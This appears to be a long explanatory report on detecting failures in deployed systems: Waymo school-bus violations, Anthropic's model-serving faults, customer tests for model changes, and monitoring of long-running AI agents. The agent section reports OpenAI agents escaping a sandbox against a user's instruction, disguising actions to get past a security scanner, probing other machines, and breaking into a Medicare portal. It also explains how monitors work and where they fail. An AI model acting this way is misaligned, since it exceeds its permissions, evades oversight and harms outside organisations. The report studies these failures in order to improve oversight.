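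The software had stopped the car and requested help, as a cautious design should, but the person who responded gave the wrong answer. November's change to the priority-vehicle feature could not have prevented this. Checking whether the fix worked therefore requires counting new violations, to see whether children are safer, and classifying each one by cause, to see what to repair next.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has solved the problem. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school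 bus safety violations* (2026). Both statements can be true if the later incidents were concentrated in the winter. That would suggest the November fix was insufficient and something Waymo did later worked better.

### How long a fix has to go without a failure

A team can first test a fix by replaying recorded encounters in simulation. This shows whether the new software handles the cases that went wrong before, but not how often it will fail in new ones. To estimate that rate, the team has to count failures in service, and even if it finds none, the rate remains somewhat uncertain.

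Suppose each encounter has a probability p of ending in a violation, independently of the others. The probability of no violations in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$e^{-pn}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Higher rates would have produced at least one violation more than 95% of the time. The same rule applies to miles.

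Waymo says that its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week. The 12 citations before the fix came over about seven weeks. At an illustrative 5,000 encounters a week, that is 12 citations in 35,000 encounters, or 3.4 citations per 10,000.

| What the team wants to show | Encounters needed with no violation | Weeks at 5,000 a week |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is below the old one | 8,750 | about 2 |
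| It has at least halved | 17,500 | 3.5 |
| It has fallen by at least 90% | 87,500 | 17.5 |

In n encounters, a single violation raises the upper bound on the violation rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and four raise it to about 9.2/n. Leaving out school holidays, the period from the fix to late January was also about seven weeks. Four violations in 35,000 encounters suggest that the rate fell by two-thirds, but the upper bound is 2.6 per 10,000, not far below the old rate. The old rate is also uncertain because it is based on only 12 citations. Waymo's January claim of a "material improvement" was therefore plausible but hard to establish so soon.

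The period without citations since March would be much stronger evidence. It includes about 20 school weeks, or 100,000 encounters on the same assumption, and would put the rate below 0.3 per 10,000. But a violation becomes a citation only if someone records and reports it, so Waymo would also need to show that the cameras were still running and that districts were still reporting violations.

Rarer events take far longer to test for. To show that something happens less than once in 100 million miles, a fleet has to drive 300 million miles without it happening. If 4,000 cars each drove 200 miles a day, this would take just over a year, and the operator would probably update the software several times before then. An update can make earlier miles irrelevant. Miles driven without passing a school bus before the August release were no evidence of how the cars would behave after it. A team can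 count earlier miles only if it has good reason to believe that the update does not affect the behaviour being tested.

### What companies have to report

NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Waymo notified the agency on the day of the Santa Monica collision and filed its required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026).

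A prompt report can still leave out the most important fact. Cruise's one-day and ten-day reports on the San Francisco collision did not mention that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Cruise's remote assistance contractors saw the car moving within seconds of the collision, but its incident team at first labelled the collision minor. In a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the time Cruise met regulators the next day. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had tried to show regulators the full video, but that internet problems had probably interfered in three meetings and nobody had pointed out the dragging. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later, and the company eventually ceased operations.

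Crash reports are also a poor way to find dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet caused a crash. The school-bus violations caused no collisions, and NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists media reports as the reason for the agency's first investigation. Stalled cars can delay an ambulance without hitting anything. Regulators would learn of these problems sooner if they required operators to report traffic violations, long stops and waiting times for remote help, along with the number of miles or encounters needed to calculate rates.

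### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo claims its robotaxis have 80% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, 91% fewer serious-injury crashes and 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. A few mistaken assumptions would be unlikely to erase differences this large. But these are the company's own figures, and they depend on comparing the robotaxis with people driving on similar roads at similar times.

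They also leave out harm that doesn't involve a crash. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a CNN investigation that found disruption to emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Because most driving is routine, an average can look excellent even if the cars do badly in a blackout or near a school bus.

Waymo says its cars perform better than people around school buses, and notes that human drivers in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 violations a year. Violations by people are certainly common, and in the January incident that NTSB examined, five other vehicles passed the same bus. But Waymo has far fewer cars in Austin than there are human drivers, so the comparison needs to account for how many times each group encountered a stopped school bus.

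In the Santa Monica collision, the Waymo car braked from about 17 mph to less than 6 mph before it hit the child. Waymo estimated from a model that an attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. This is evidence that the car braked well, but the comparison assumes the human would have started at the same speed. A careful driver might have been going slower past double-parked cars outside a school at drop-off time. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo intends its cars to behave in school zones at those hours, including whether they keep to the speed limit.

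## A language-model service degraded by infrastructure faults

Cameras on Austin's school buses gave the district an independent record of what Waymo's cars did wrong. A company that serves a language model to millions of people has no such record of the model's errors, because most responses have no reference answer to be checked against and nobody grades them. In early August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's language model, began to complain that its answers had become worse. Many of them were right, although Anthropic had not retrained the model. The company eventually found three faults in the infrastructure that runs Claude and described them in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

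A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and separate code then picks one. Anthropic runs this process on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. It sells access directly and through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. A fault in any of this hardware or software can change the model's answers even though its parameters stay the same.

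### Three faults in three weeks

From 5 August, some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers. Anthropic had configured these servers for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once, and they gave worse answers to ordinary short requests. The postmortem doesn't explain why. The fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which divides requests among servers, sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests to the model.

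The faults affected users unevenly because follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first one, so one user could get a series of poor answers while another got none. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

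The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic deployed a wrong setting to its TPU servers. An optimization meant to speed up the model occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. Answers to English questions could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and generated code could contain obvious syntax errors.

The third fault was in the code that picks the next token. To avoid nonsense, this code considers only the most probable tokens, typically those that together account for 99% or 99.9% of the probability. In December 2024 Anthropic had found that its TPU code sometimes dropped the most probable token. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so different steps could rank different tokens first. Engineers added a workaround. On 26 August 2025 they deployed what they believed was a proper fix and removed the workaround, which exposed a different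 bug in the compiler, the program that translates their code into instructions for the chip. The bug affected a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. This method was supposed to make mistakes only among improbable tokens, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results.

Suppose the next token in a program should be a closing bracket, and the model gives it a probability of 97%. If the code that selects tokens loses the bracket, it picks from the tokens that share the other 3%, nearly all of which are wrong. The user then gets a program that doesn't run, even though the model's probabilities were right.

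| Fault | Models affected | Share of requests at its worst | Began | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 16% | 5 August | Fix deployed from 4 September, complete on Anthropic's own service by 16 September |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | Not published | 25 August | 2 September (the Opus models were affected only until 28 August) |
| Compiler error | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Not published | 26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

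Anthropic doesn't give a separate discovery date for each fault. It opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first fault began, because complaints had become more frequent and persistent. It then disclosed the faults in stages. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) pointed to an early notice that Opus 4 and 4.1 had performed worse for 56.5 hours, which fits the dates of the corrupted output. The company's status log, *Model output quality* (2025), described two faults on 9 September and added Opus 3 to the affected models three days later. Anthropic published its full account on 17 September.

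### Why Anthropic's tests missed them

Anthropic was already using benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and staged releases, but concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. The evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A model that writes one wrong line of code may correct it later, so the final program passes the test, but the user has still waited longer and read a muddled answer.

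The evaluations also did not run continuously on the live service. A test that goes straight to a correctly configured server can't detect that other requests are going to the wrong one. The compiler bug was hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The result could depend on which operations ran beforehand or whether debugging tools were on.

User reports were the best evidence available, but they were confusing. Each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so together the reports looked like random variation. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback, so engineers often couldn't examine the answers users complained about. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change,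 which had seemed routine.

### How many graded answers a two-point drop requires

Suppose Claude normally passes 80% of a set of tasks, and a fault lowers this to 78%. A team grades n answers from before the change and n from after it. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates, the number needed is roughly

$$n\approx 6.2\times\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

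The 6.2 comes from the two probabilities the team has chosen. The denominator is the square of the drop, so halving the drop makes the test about four times as large.

| Pass rate after the change | Graded answers needed on each side |
|---|---|
| 70% | 230 |
| 75% | 860 |
| 78% | 5,100 |
| 79% | 20,000 |

A team that runs the test every day needs a stricter limit on false alarms. Reducing the chance of a false alarm to 0.1% would raise the sample size needed to detect a two-point drop to about 12,800.

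Many benchmarks are much smaller than this. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran a set of school mathematics problems four times on the same small Llama 3 model, and the scores had a standard deviation of 4.7 points. A single run before and after a change can't reveal a two-point drop on a benchmark that noisy.

Asking the same questions before and after helps because differences in difficulty cancel out. If 5% of questions go from pass to fail and 3% go from fail to pass, again a net drop of two points, about 1,200 questions are enough, each answered twice. This is still a lot for a person to grade, but it is manageable where software can check the answers.

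### How an average hides a fault in 1% of traffic

Suppose a fault affects only 1% of requests and lowers their pass rate from 80% to 40%. The service then fails on most of them, but the overall pass rate falls by only 0.4 points, to 79.6%. Detecting that drop would take about 125,000 graded answers in each of the two samples being compared.

If the team records which group of servers produced each answer, it can compare the groups instead. It can then detect a fall from 80% to 40% with about 25 answers from the faulty group and 25 from a healthy one. A random sample of 2,500 answers would include about 25 from the faulty group, but sampling each group separately would require fewer answers in total.

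The team has to choose the right way to divide the traffic, which is difficult. Dividing it by server group would have exposed the routing fault, while dividing it by chip type might have exposed the other two. The more groups the team monitors, the stricter the false-alarm limit for each one has to be.

Sample size probably doesn't explain why Anthropic took so long to understand the worst days. With the same hypothetical drop in pass rate, a fault in 16% of requests lowers the average by 6.4 points, and detecting that takes only about 530 graded answers on each side of the comparison. A team that graded live answers every day could have noticed it quickly. In early August, when the fault affected 0.8% of requests, even a large daily test would have missed it unless the team analyzed each server's results separately.

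Software can detect some symptoms without grading the answers, for example by scanning every answer to an English question for Thai characters. If these characters normally almost never appear in such answers, a handful of cases justifies an investigation, however small their share of the traffic.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process and replaced the approximate method of finding probable tokens with an exact one, accepting a small loss of efficiency. It said it had developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and would run quality evaluations continuously on the live service. It also promised better tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy.

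Running evaluations on the live service is the most important of these changes because it is the only one that directly targets the routing fault. But averaging all the results together will hide a fault that affects only 1% of requests.

### Claude Code in 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic published another account of falling quality, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Complaints had been public for some time. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported on them in Fortune on 14 April 2026, nine days before Anthropic's account. Anthropic said that its API, through which developers' programs use the model directly, was unaffected. The cause this time lay in the product built around the model, not in a change to the model itself. The 2025 faults had not come from a model change either, unlike the problems with OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o.

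On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long periods of thinking could make the program appear frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had produced slightly worse results and much shorter waits for most tasks. Users disliked the tradeoff, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. A monitor looking for faults would not have detected the change, because no component had failed.

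A change on 26 March introduced a bug. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once, to save time and cost. Instead, the program deleted older reasoning again at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and became forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed the bug. An evaluation that starts a fresh session for each task would never trigger it. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

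On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short to the system prompt, the text that the model receives before the user's request. It had tested the instruction for several weeks without finding a problem. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the prompt to measure each one's effect on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and they withdrew the instruction on 20 April. If the pass rate fell three percentage points from 80%, detecting the drop would take about 2,300 answers with the instruction and 2,300 without it, using different questions for each group.

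Most of the 2025 gaps recurred. The evaluations initially failed to reproduce the problems, and the complaints were again hard to distinguish from normal variation. Because the three changes reached different users at different times, the result again looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Two unrelated internal experiments also kept staff from noticing that reasoning was being deleted, much as the December workaround had hidden the compiler error.

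Anthropic's 2026 account doesn't say whether the continuous evaluations promised in 2025 covered Claude Code. The prompt change lasted only four days, but engineers found it during an investigation already under way, so its short duration is weak evidence that routine monitoring had improved. Anthropic's new commitments fit the failures more closely. More staff will use the same version as the public, and Anthropic will run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every system prompt change and gradually release changes that might reduce quality.

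### Tests that customers can run themselves

Customers have more difficulty than the provider in diagnosing faults, because they see only the model's answers. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may notice more errors without knowing whether the model, its own software or its users have changed.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a two-sample test, in which the customer compares a service's answers to a fixed set of prompts with answers from an earlier date or from a trusted copy of the model. Its kernel test treats two answers as similar if they often have the same token in the same position. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median 77% chance of detecting changes such as a watermark or quantization, which stores a model's parameters less precisely to save memory. In summer 2024 the researchers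 tested 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models, at less than $1 each, and found that the answers from 11 differed from those produced by the weights Meta had published.

Repeating such a test every hour soon becomes expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper method for services that return the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. The researchers send the letter "x", request one token and compare the average log probabilities from two periods. These averages vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the test checks whether the difference is larger than random reshuffling of the data would produce.

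Only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore developed a test that needs only the output. It uses prompts for which two first tokens are almost exactly tied. If the network gives them scores z₁ and z₂, the ratio of their probabilities is

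$$\frac{p_1}{p_2}=e^{(z_1-z_2)/T}$$

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. Suppose a small change to the model moves the scores apart by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities shift from 50:50 to about 50.2:49.8, which is practically undetectable. At a temperature of 0.001, the ratio becomes about 22,000 to 1, and one of the tokens all but disappears.

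The test samples five such prompts three times each. If both tokens are equally likely, the chance of getting the same token all three times is 1 in 4 for a single prompt, but about 1 in 1,000 for all five. Fifteen short requests can therefore provide strong evidence of a change.

The table shows how well each test distinguished changed models from unchanged ones, measured by AUC, and how much running the test hourly would cost at the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

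| Test | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.67 | $146 |
| Log probability tracking | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Tied first tokens | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The last row comes from a later experiment with nine models instead of five, so the comparison is approximate. Many of the changes were deliberately tiny, some as small as a single step of further training, which partly explains the low score for model equality testing.

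On live services, log probability tracking identified 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints (individual models offered by particular providers) in just over four months. The researchers asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details. The test with tied tokens found lasting changes in 8 of 53 endpoints over 23 days. One of these changes had a public explanation. The provider Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

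These tests work best when a change affects every request. Cai and colleagues found that model equality testing did no better than chance when a quantized version supplied only 20% of the answers. Anthropic's routing fault affected 0.8% of requests for most of August. A customer sending 15 test requests a day would have reached a wrongly configured server about once every eight days, and a single odd answer would not have been enough to raise an alarm.

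*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test meant to improve detection when a provider mixes two models. The test compares each answer from the service with 100 answers from a trusted local copy. Averaged over every possible share of substituted answers, it detected heavily quantized (4-bit) models 39% to 64% of the time, but more lightly quantized (8-bit) ones only 5% to 13%. The test requires a copy of the model, which customers can't get for Claude.

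Resellers are a separate risk because they may not supply the advertised model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports that one reseller's answers, sold as GPT-5, differed statistically from the official service's. *KBF* (2026) presents a test that identifies models by the limits of their knowledge. The test caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money and raised no false alarms on 16 genuine services. With only 16 checks, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence.

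Cai and colleagues suggest that providers could run models in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the chip that can prove which code and parameters it is running. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced tokens produced per second by less than 3%. Such an environment would expose a secret substitution, but it wouldn't have prevented Anthropic's compiler error, because it doesn't check whether the code is correct.

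A change test also can't show whether the answers have become worse. For example, one of the 37 suspected changes was probably a superficial difference in how the service converted tokens into text. A customer can therefore use the test as Cao uses tests on inputs, to decide when to grade the service on a set of the customer's own tasks. The customer should also rerun those tasks on a schedule, because the change test may never detect a fault that affects only some requests.

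## Long-running AI agents and the delay before an incident is noticed

When a language model works for hours as an agent, a customer testing it needs to do more than judge each output separately, because harm can come from a combination of actions that each look acceptable. For example, an office agent with permission to read customer files and send email could cause a data breach by reading a file and emailing its contents to a stranger, without exceeding either permission.

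An agent may also work with websites and databases that belong to other people. A wrong answer usually does no harm until someone relies on it, but an agent can copy or change something in another organisation's system before anyone reads its output. The agent's developer may be unable to undo the damage, and the system's owner may never notice it.

### Why long sessions are hard to monitor

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance at each step of doing something its user would not have approved, and that a monitor judging each step separately raises a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 harmless steps. If the steps are independent, the chances of at least one unapproved action and at least one false alarm both grow quickly as the session gets longer.

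| Steps in the session | Chance of an unwanted action | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 1% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 99% |

The same monitor that rarely interrupts a ten-step task would interrupt most thousand-step ones.

Considering the steps together lets weak evidence add up. Suppose 1 session in 10,000 involves an attempt to get round a restriction. A certain kind of step, such as rewording a request that has just failed, is three times as likely in those sessions as in ordinary ones. After k such steps, the odds that this is one of those sessions are

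$$\frac{3^k}{9{,}999}$$

One such step leaves the probability at about 3 in 10,000. Eight raise it to about 40%, enough to justify pausing the session. But this calculation treats each step as independent evidence, and a broken website could cause all eight retries, so the monitor also has to take into account what the agent is trying to achieve.

Rereading an agent's whole history after every step takes a lot of compute. Over 1,000 steps, the monitor processes about 500,000 steps. Rereading only after every 50 steps reduces this to 10,500, but if an incident begins on the first step after a check, the agent can take 49 more steps before the next check.

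### OpenAI's internal pause

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving a limited number of staff access to an agent that could work alone for very long periods. Its underlying model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, which led to behaviour that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured.

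In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user had told it to post the results only to an internal Slack channel, but the contest's instructions were to submit them publicly. The model followed the contest's instructions and spent an hour finding a way past its sandbox, an isolated environment meant to prevent outside access.

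OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-breaking entries cited it, and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 used its findings in its own entry. Nobody seems to have been harmed, but rolling back the model would not have withdrawn the information, whereas it might have if the output had stayed inside the company.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. A security scanner blocked the first attempt, so the model disguised what it was doing to get past it. Each step could pass a check on single actions. NIST lists deceptive behaviour as hard to detect, but this model stated its purpose both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning. A monitor that read this text would have had strong evidence, though a model that did not state its reasons would be harder to catch.

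OpenAI paused internal access after incidents like these. It then built new tests, trained the model further, added a monitor and gave users a better view of what the agent was doing. It restored limited access only after testing these changes.

### Turning incidents into tests

An incident gives developers a realistic situation in which the model is known to fail, which they often lack. They can recreate the task and the obstacle the agent met, run the agent repeatedly and count how often it crosses the same boundary. They can then use this setup as a regression test for behaviour.

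The test also has to last long enough. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, a weakness that a five-minute test could easily miss. Anthropic's tests similarly missed a problem in which Claude Code lost its earlier reasoning only in sessions that users had left and resumed. OpenAI reported that training the model to remember instructions kept it within bounds for longer, and that better results on the incident-based tests coincided with safer behaviour in use, but it published no figures for either improvement.

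It takes about 300 sessions without a violation to show, with 95% confidence, that a long-running agent crosses a boundary in fewer than 1% of sessions. If each session lasts ten hours, that is 3,000 hours of agent time for one kind of incident. These tests also cover only failures that someone has already noticed, so they cannot replace monitoring.

### What OpenAI reports about its monitor

The new monitor reviews the agent's whole sequence of actions so far for signs that it is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who examines what happened and decides whether the agent should continue. But the user wants the task finished and may be poorly placed to judge a risk to someone else's system.

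OpenAI tested the monitor by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and running the model again with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. It did not give a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

This is weak evidence of how well the monitor would handle something new. OpenAI drew both the tests and the replayed situations from past incidents, so the replay may mostly have repeated problems the team had already worked on. The model also did not always misbehave again, so it is unclear how many violations the monitor had a chance to catch. Even if it had caught 20 out of 20 serious violations, its true miss rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

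OpenAI also assigned the severity ratings itself. In one of the missed cases, the agent explored other machines belonging to its user and tried but failed to enter machines belonging to other employees. In another, it issued a command to end every process it had permission to end on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran. If the severity rating is low because no damage occurred, it is partly the result of luck.

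On false alarms, OpenAI says only that the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions. A monitor can catch almost everything by pausing almost every session, so the detection claim means little without knowing how many ordinary sessions the monitor stopped.

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it began restoring access. A month earlier, one of its agents had entered an Australian government server, and the company did not find out until August. That agent was in training and evaluation, so the incident doesn't contradict a statement about internal use, but it shows that an absence of known incidents can be weak evidence that none occurred.

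### The Medicare portal incident

The agent's task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. OpenAI intended its models to answer such questions from published statistics, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The agent had trouble finding the figures and gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, where it ran commands and retrieved internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's medical records.

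The model was experimental, not meant for release, and running without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It had not been deployed in the usual sense, but the portal was a live service. A test that can reach live services needs the same monitoring as a deployed product.

OpenAI emailed the government 83 days after the access, according to the Australian dates in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament on 23 November. The dates in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), 18 June for the access and 10 September for the email, are 84 days apart because the first is in American time and the second in Australian time.

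| Stage | Dates in Australian time | Length |
|---|---|---|
| The agent accesses the portal | 19 June, around 4–5 a.m. | Apparently about an hour |
| OpenAI detects the access | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI confirms the facts and notifies the agency | 12 August or earlier to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| The agency finds the email | 10 to 11 September | 1.5 days |
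| The agency confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |

The vulnerability therefore stayed open for 88 days after the agent found it. The agent was only looking up the cost of skin medicines, but anyone else who found the vulnerability during that time could have used it to do harm.

### Which part monitoring could have shortened

Detection took 54 days, about two-thirds of the delay, and better monitoring at OpenAI could have removed most of that time. The company says its current systems would have detected the activity and paged staff for urgent review, according to IT-Online. This is plausible, but engineers who know about an incident can easily make their monitor detect it. A better test would be to run the monitor on incidents its designers had never seen.

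Paging staff may also be too slow to prevent an intrusion that takes an hour. The access happened around midday in San Francisco, where OpenAI's security team is based, so someone could have responded quickly. At night, the agent might well have finished before anyone responded. A monitor that pauses the session automatically does not have to wait for staff.

Monitoring would not have shortened the 29 days OpenAI took to report the access after detecting it. If OpenAI had detected the access immediately and still taken 29 days to report it, Australia would have heard on 18 July. If OpenAI had instead reported the access on 12 August, when its security team had documented it, the total delay would have been 54 days.

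OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. OpenAI has not said when it finished confirming them, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the gap it spent checking the facts and how much it spent deciding whether and how to report.

Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, confirmed the vulnerability four days after finding the email, with a weekend in between. Its task was easier because it knew its own system and OpenAI had told it where to look. The owner of a system can often check the facts faster, which is a good reason to notify it early.

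OpenAI's first notice seems to have been unreliable despite the extra time. According to Information Age, the email of 10 September said the company had found no evidence that the agent accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. But IT-Online's account of 29 September lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved. Unless the email and the account use the word differently, OpenAI had investigated for four weeks and missed a fact that the agency needed to protect its systems.

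At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had learned to inform those affected "even with partial information". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have been discovered without the email. The portal's own monitoring had apparently failed too. Logs kept by a website's owner could serve the same purpose as the cameras on Austin's school buses, because neither depends on the developer noticing or reporting a problem. Kwon urged Australian organisations to invest more in such safeguards. This is sensible advice, but it moves some of the cost of controlling OpenAI's agents onto the people they affect.

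### Searching through old sessions

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then began reviewing earlier activity, and it found the Medicare incident only because of that review. The review covered billions of training and evaluation runs. By October it involved about 50 petabytes of data and 7,000 dedicated GPUs and cost more than US$500,000 a day, according to Information Age. By then, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents.

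At this scale, even a very accurate monitor produces a lot of work. If it wrongly flags 1 run in 100,000, a billion runs produce 10,000 false alarms. At 15 minutes each, people would need 2,500 hours to dismiss them. Monitoring each run as it happens spreads this work out and finds real incidents while someone can still limit the damage, but it doesn't reduce the total.

OpenAI has also made such incidents less likely by blocking live internet access in these research environments and giving agents stored copies of web pages instead. It has paused training and evaluation with tools for its most capable models until it is confident in additional safeguards. An agent that sees only stored pages can't break into the original website, even without monitoring. But this makes the tests less like real use, where agents interact with live systems. A model that behaves well on stored pages may still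 need close monitoring when it first gets internet access.

### Reporting rules and the time before detection

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the October inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said his company would already notify Australian authorities within days. Companies currently decide whether to report, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including mandatory reporting, and planned to introduce legislation in 2027. It has not published the full review, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

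A reporting deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident would have affected only the last 29 of the 83 days. It could also discourage companies from looking for incidents, because they don't have to report the ones they never find. To shorten the first 54 days, the rules would also have to require companies to monitor their agents and keep the records investigators need.

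## Models trained on their users' reactions

Some companies now retrain their models every few hours using online reinforcement learning, a fast form of continuous learning. They release a model, turn users' reactions into numerical rewards, and adjust the model's parameters to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. A developer investigating an agent's misbehaviour usually starts by rerunning the version that caused it, but at this pace several newer versions may have replaced that one before anyone notices the problem. The method also makes monitoring harder because the reactions that might reveal a bad model are also used to train the next one.

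The code editor Cursor uses this method for two models. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion that the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, Cursor, March 2026) describes Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands on request.

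### How Cursor's loop works

Cursor starts each Composer training cycle by collecting billions of tokens from users' interactions with the deployed version. It converts users' responses into rewards and uses these to update the model's parameters. It then runs the updated model through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench. If there is no significant regression, Cursor releases the new version and repeats the cycle.

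| | Tab | Composer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Over 400 million requests a day | Billions of tokens per cycle |
| Length of a cycle | 1.5 to 2 hours | About 5 hours |
| Reported results | 21% fewer suggestions, 28% higher acceptance rate | Edits that stay in the code up 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages down 3.13%, delay down 10.3% |

At one release every five hours, Cursor could ship more than 30 versions of Composer in a week. Suppose each version loses 0.1 percentage points on some skill, starting from a pass rate of 80%. Detecting a loss that small would take about two million graded answers from each of the two versions compared, so every version would pass a test against its predecessor, but after 30 releases the loss would total 3 points. A team can catch this slow decline by also comparing each candidate with a fixed version from, say, a month earlier. The same comparison can reveal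 forgetting, in which training on new data damages earlier skills.

### When a suggestion is worth showing

Tab has to decide whether to suggest anything at all, because an unwanted suggestion interrupts the programmer. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

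$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

This is positive only when p is above 25%.

| Chance of acceptance | Expected reward for suggesting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.15 | Show nothing |
| 25% | 0 | No difference |
| 40% | 0.15 | Suggest |
| 90% | 0.65 | Suggest |

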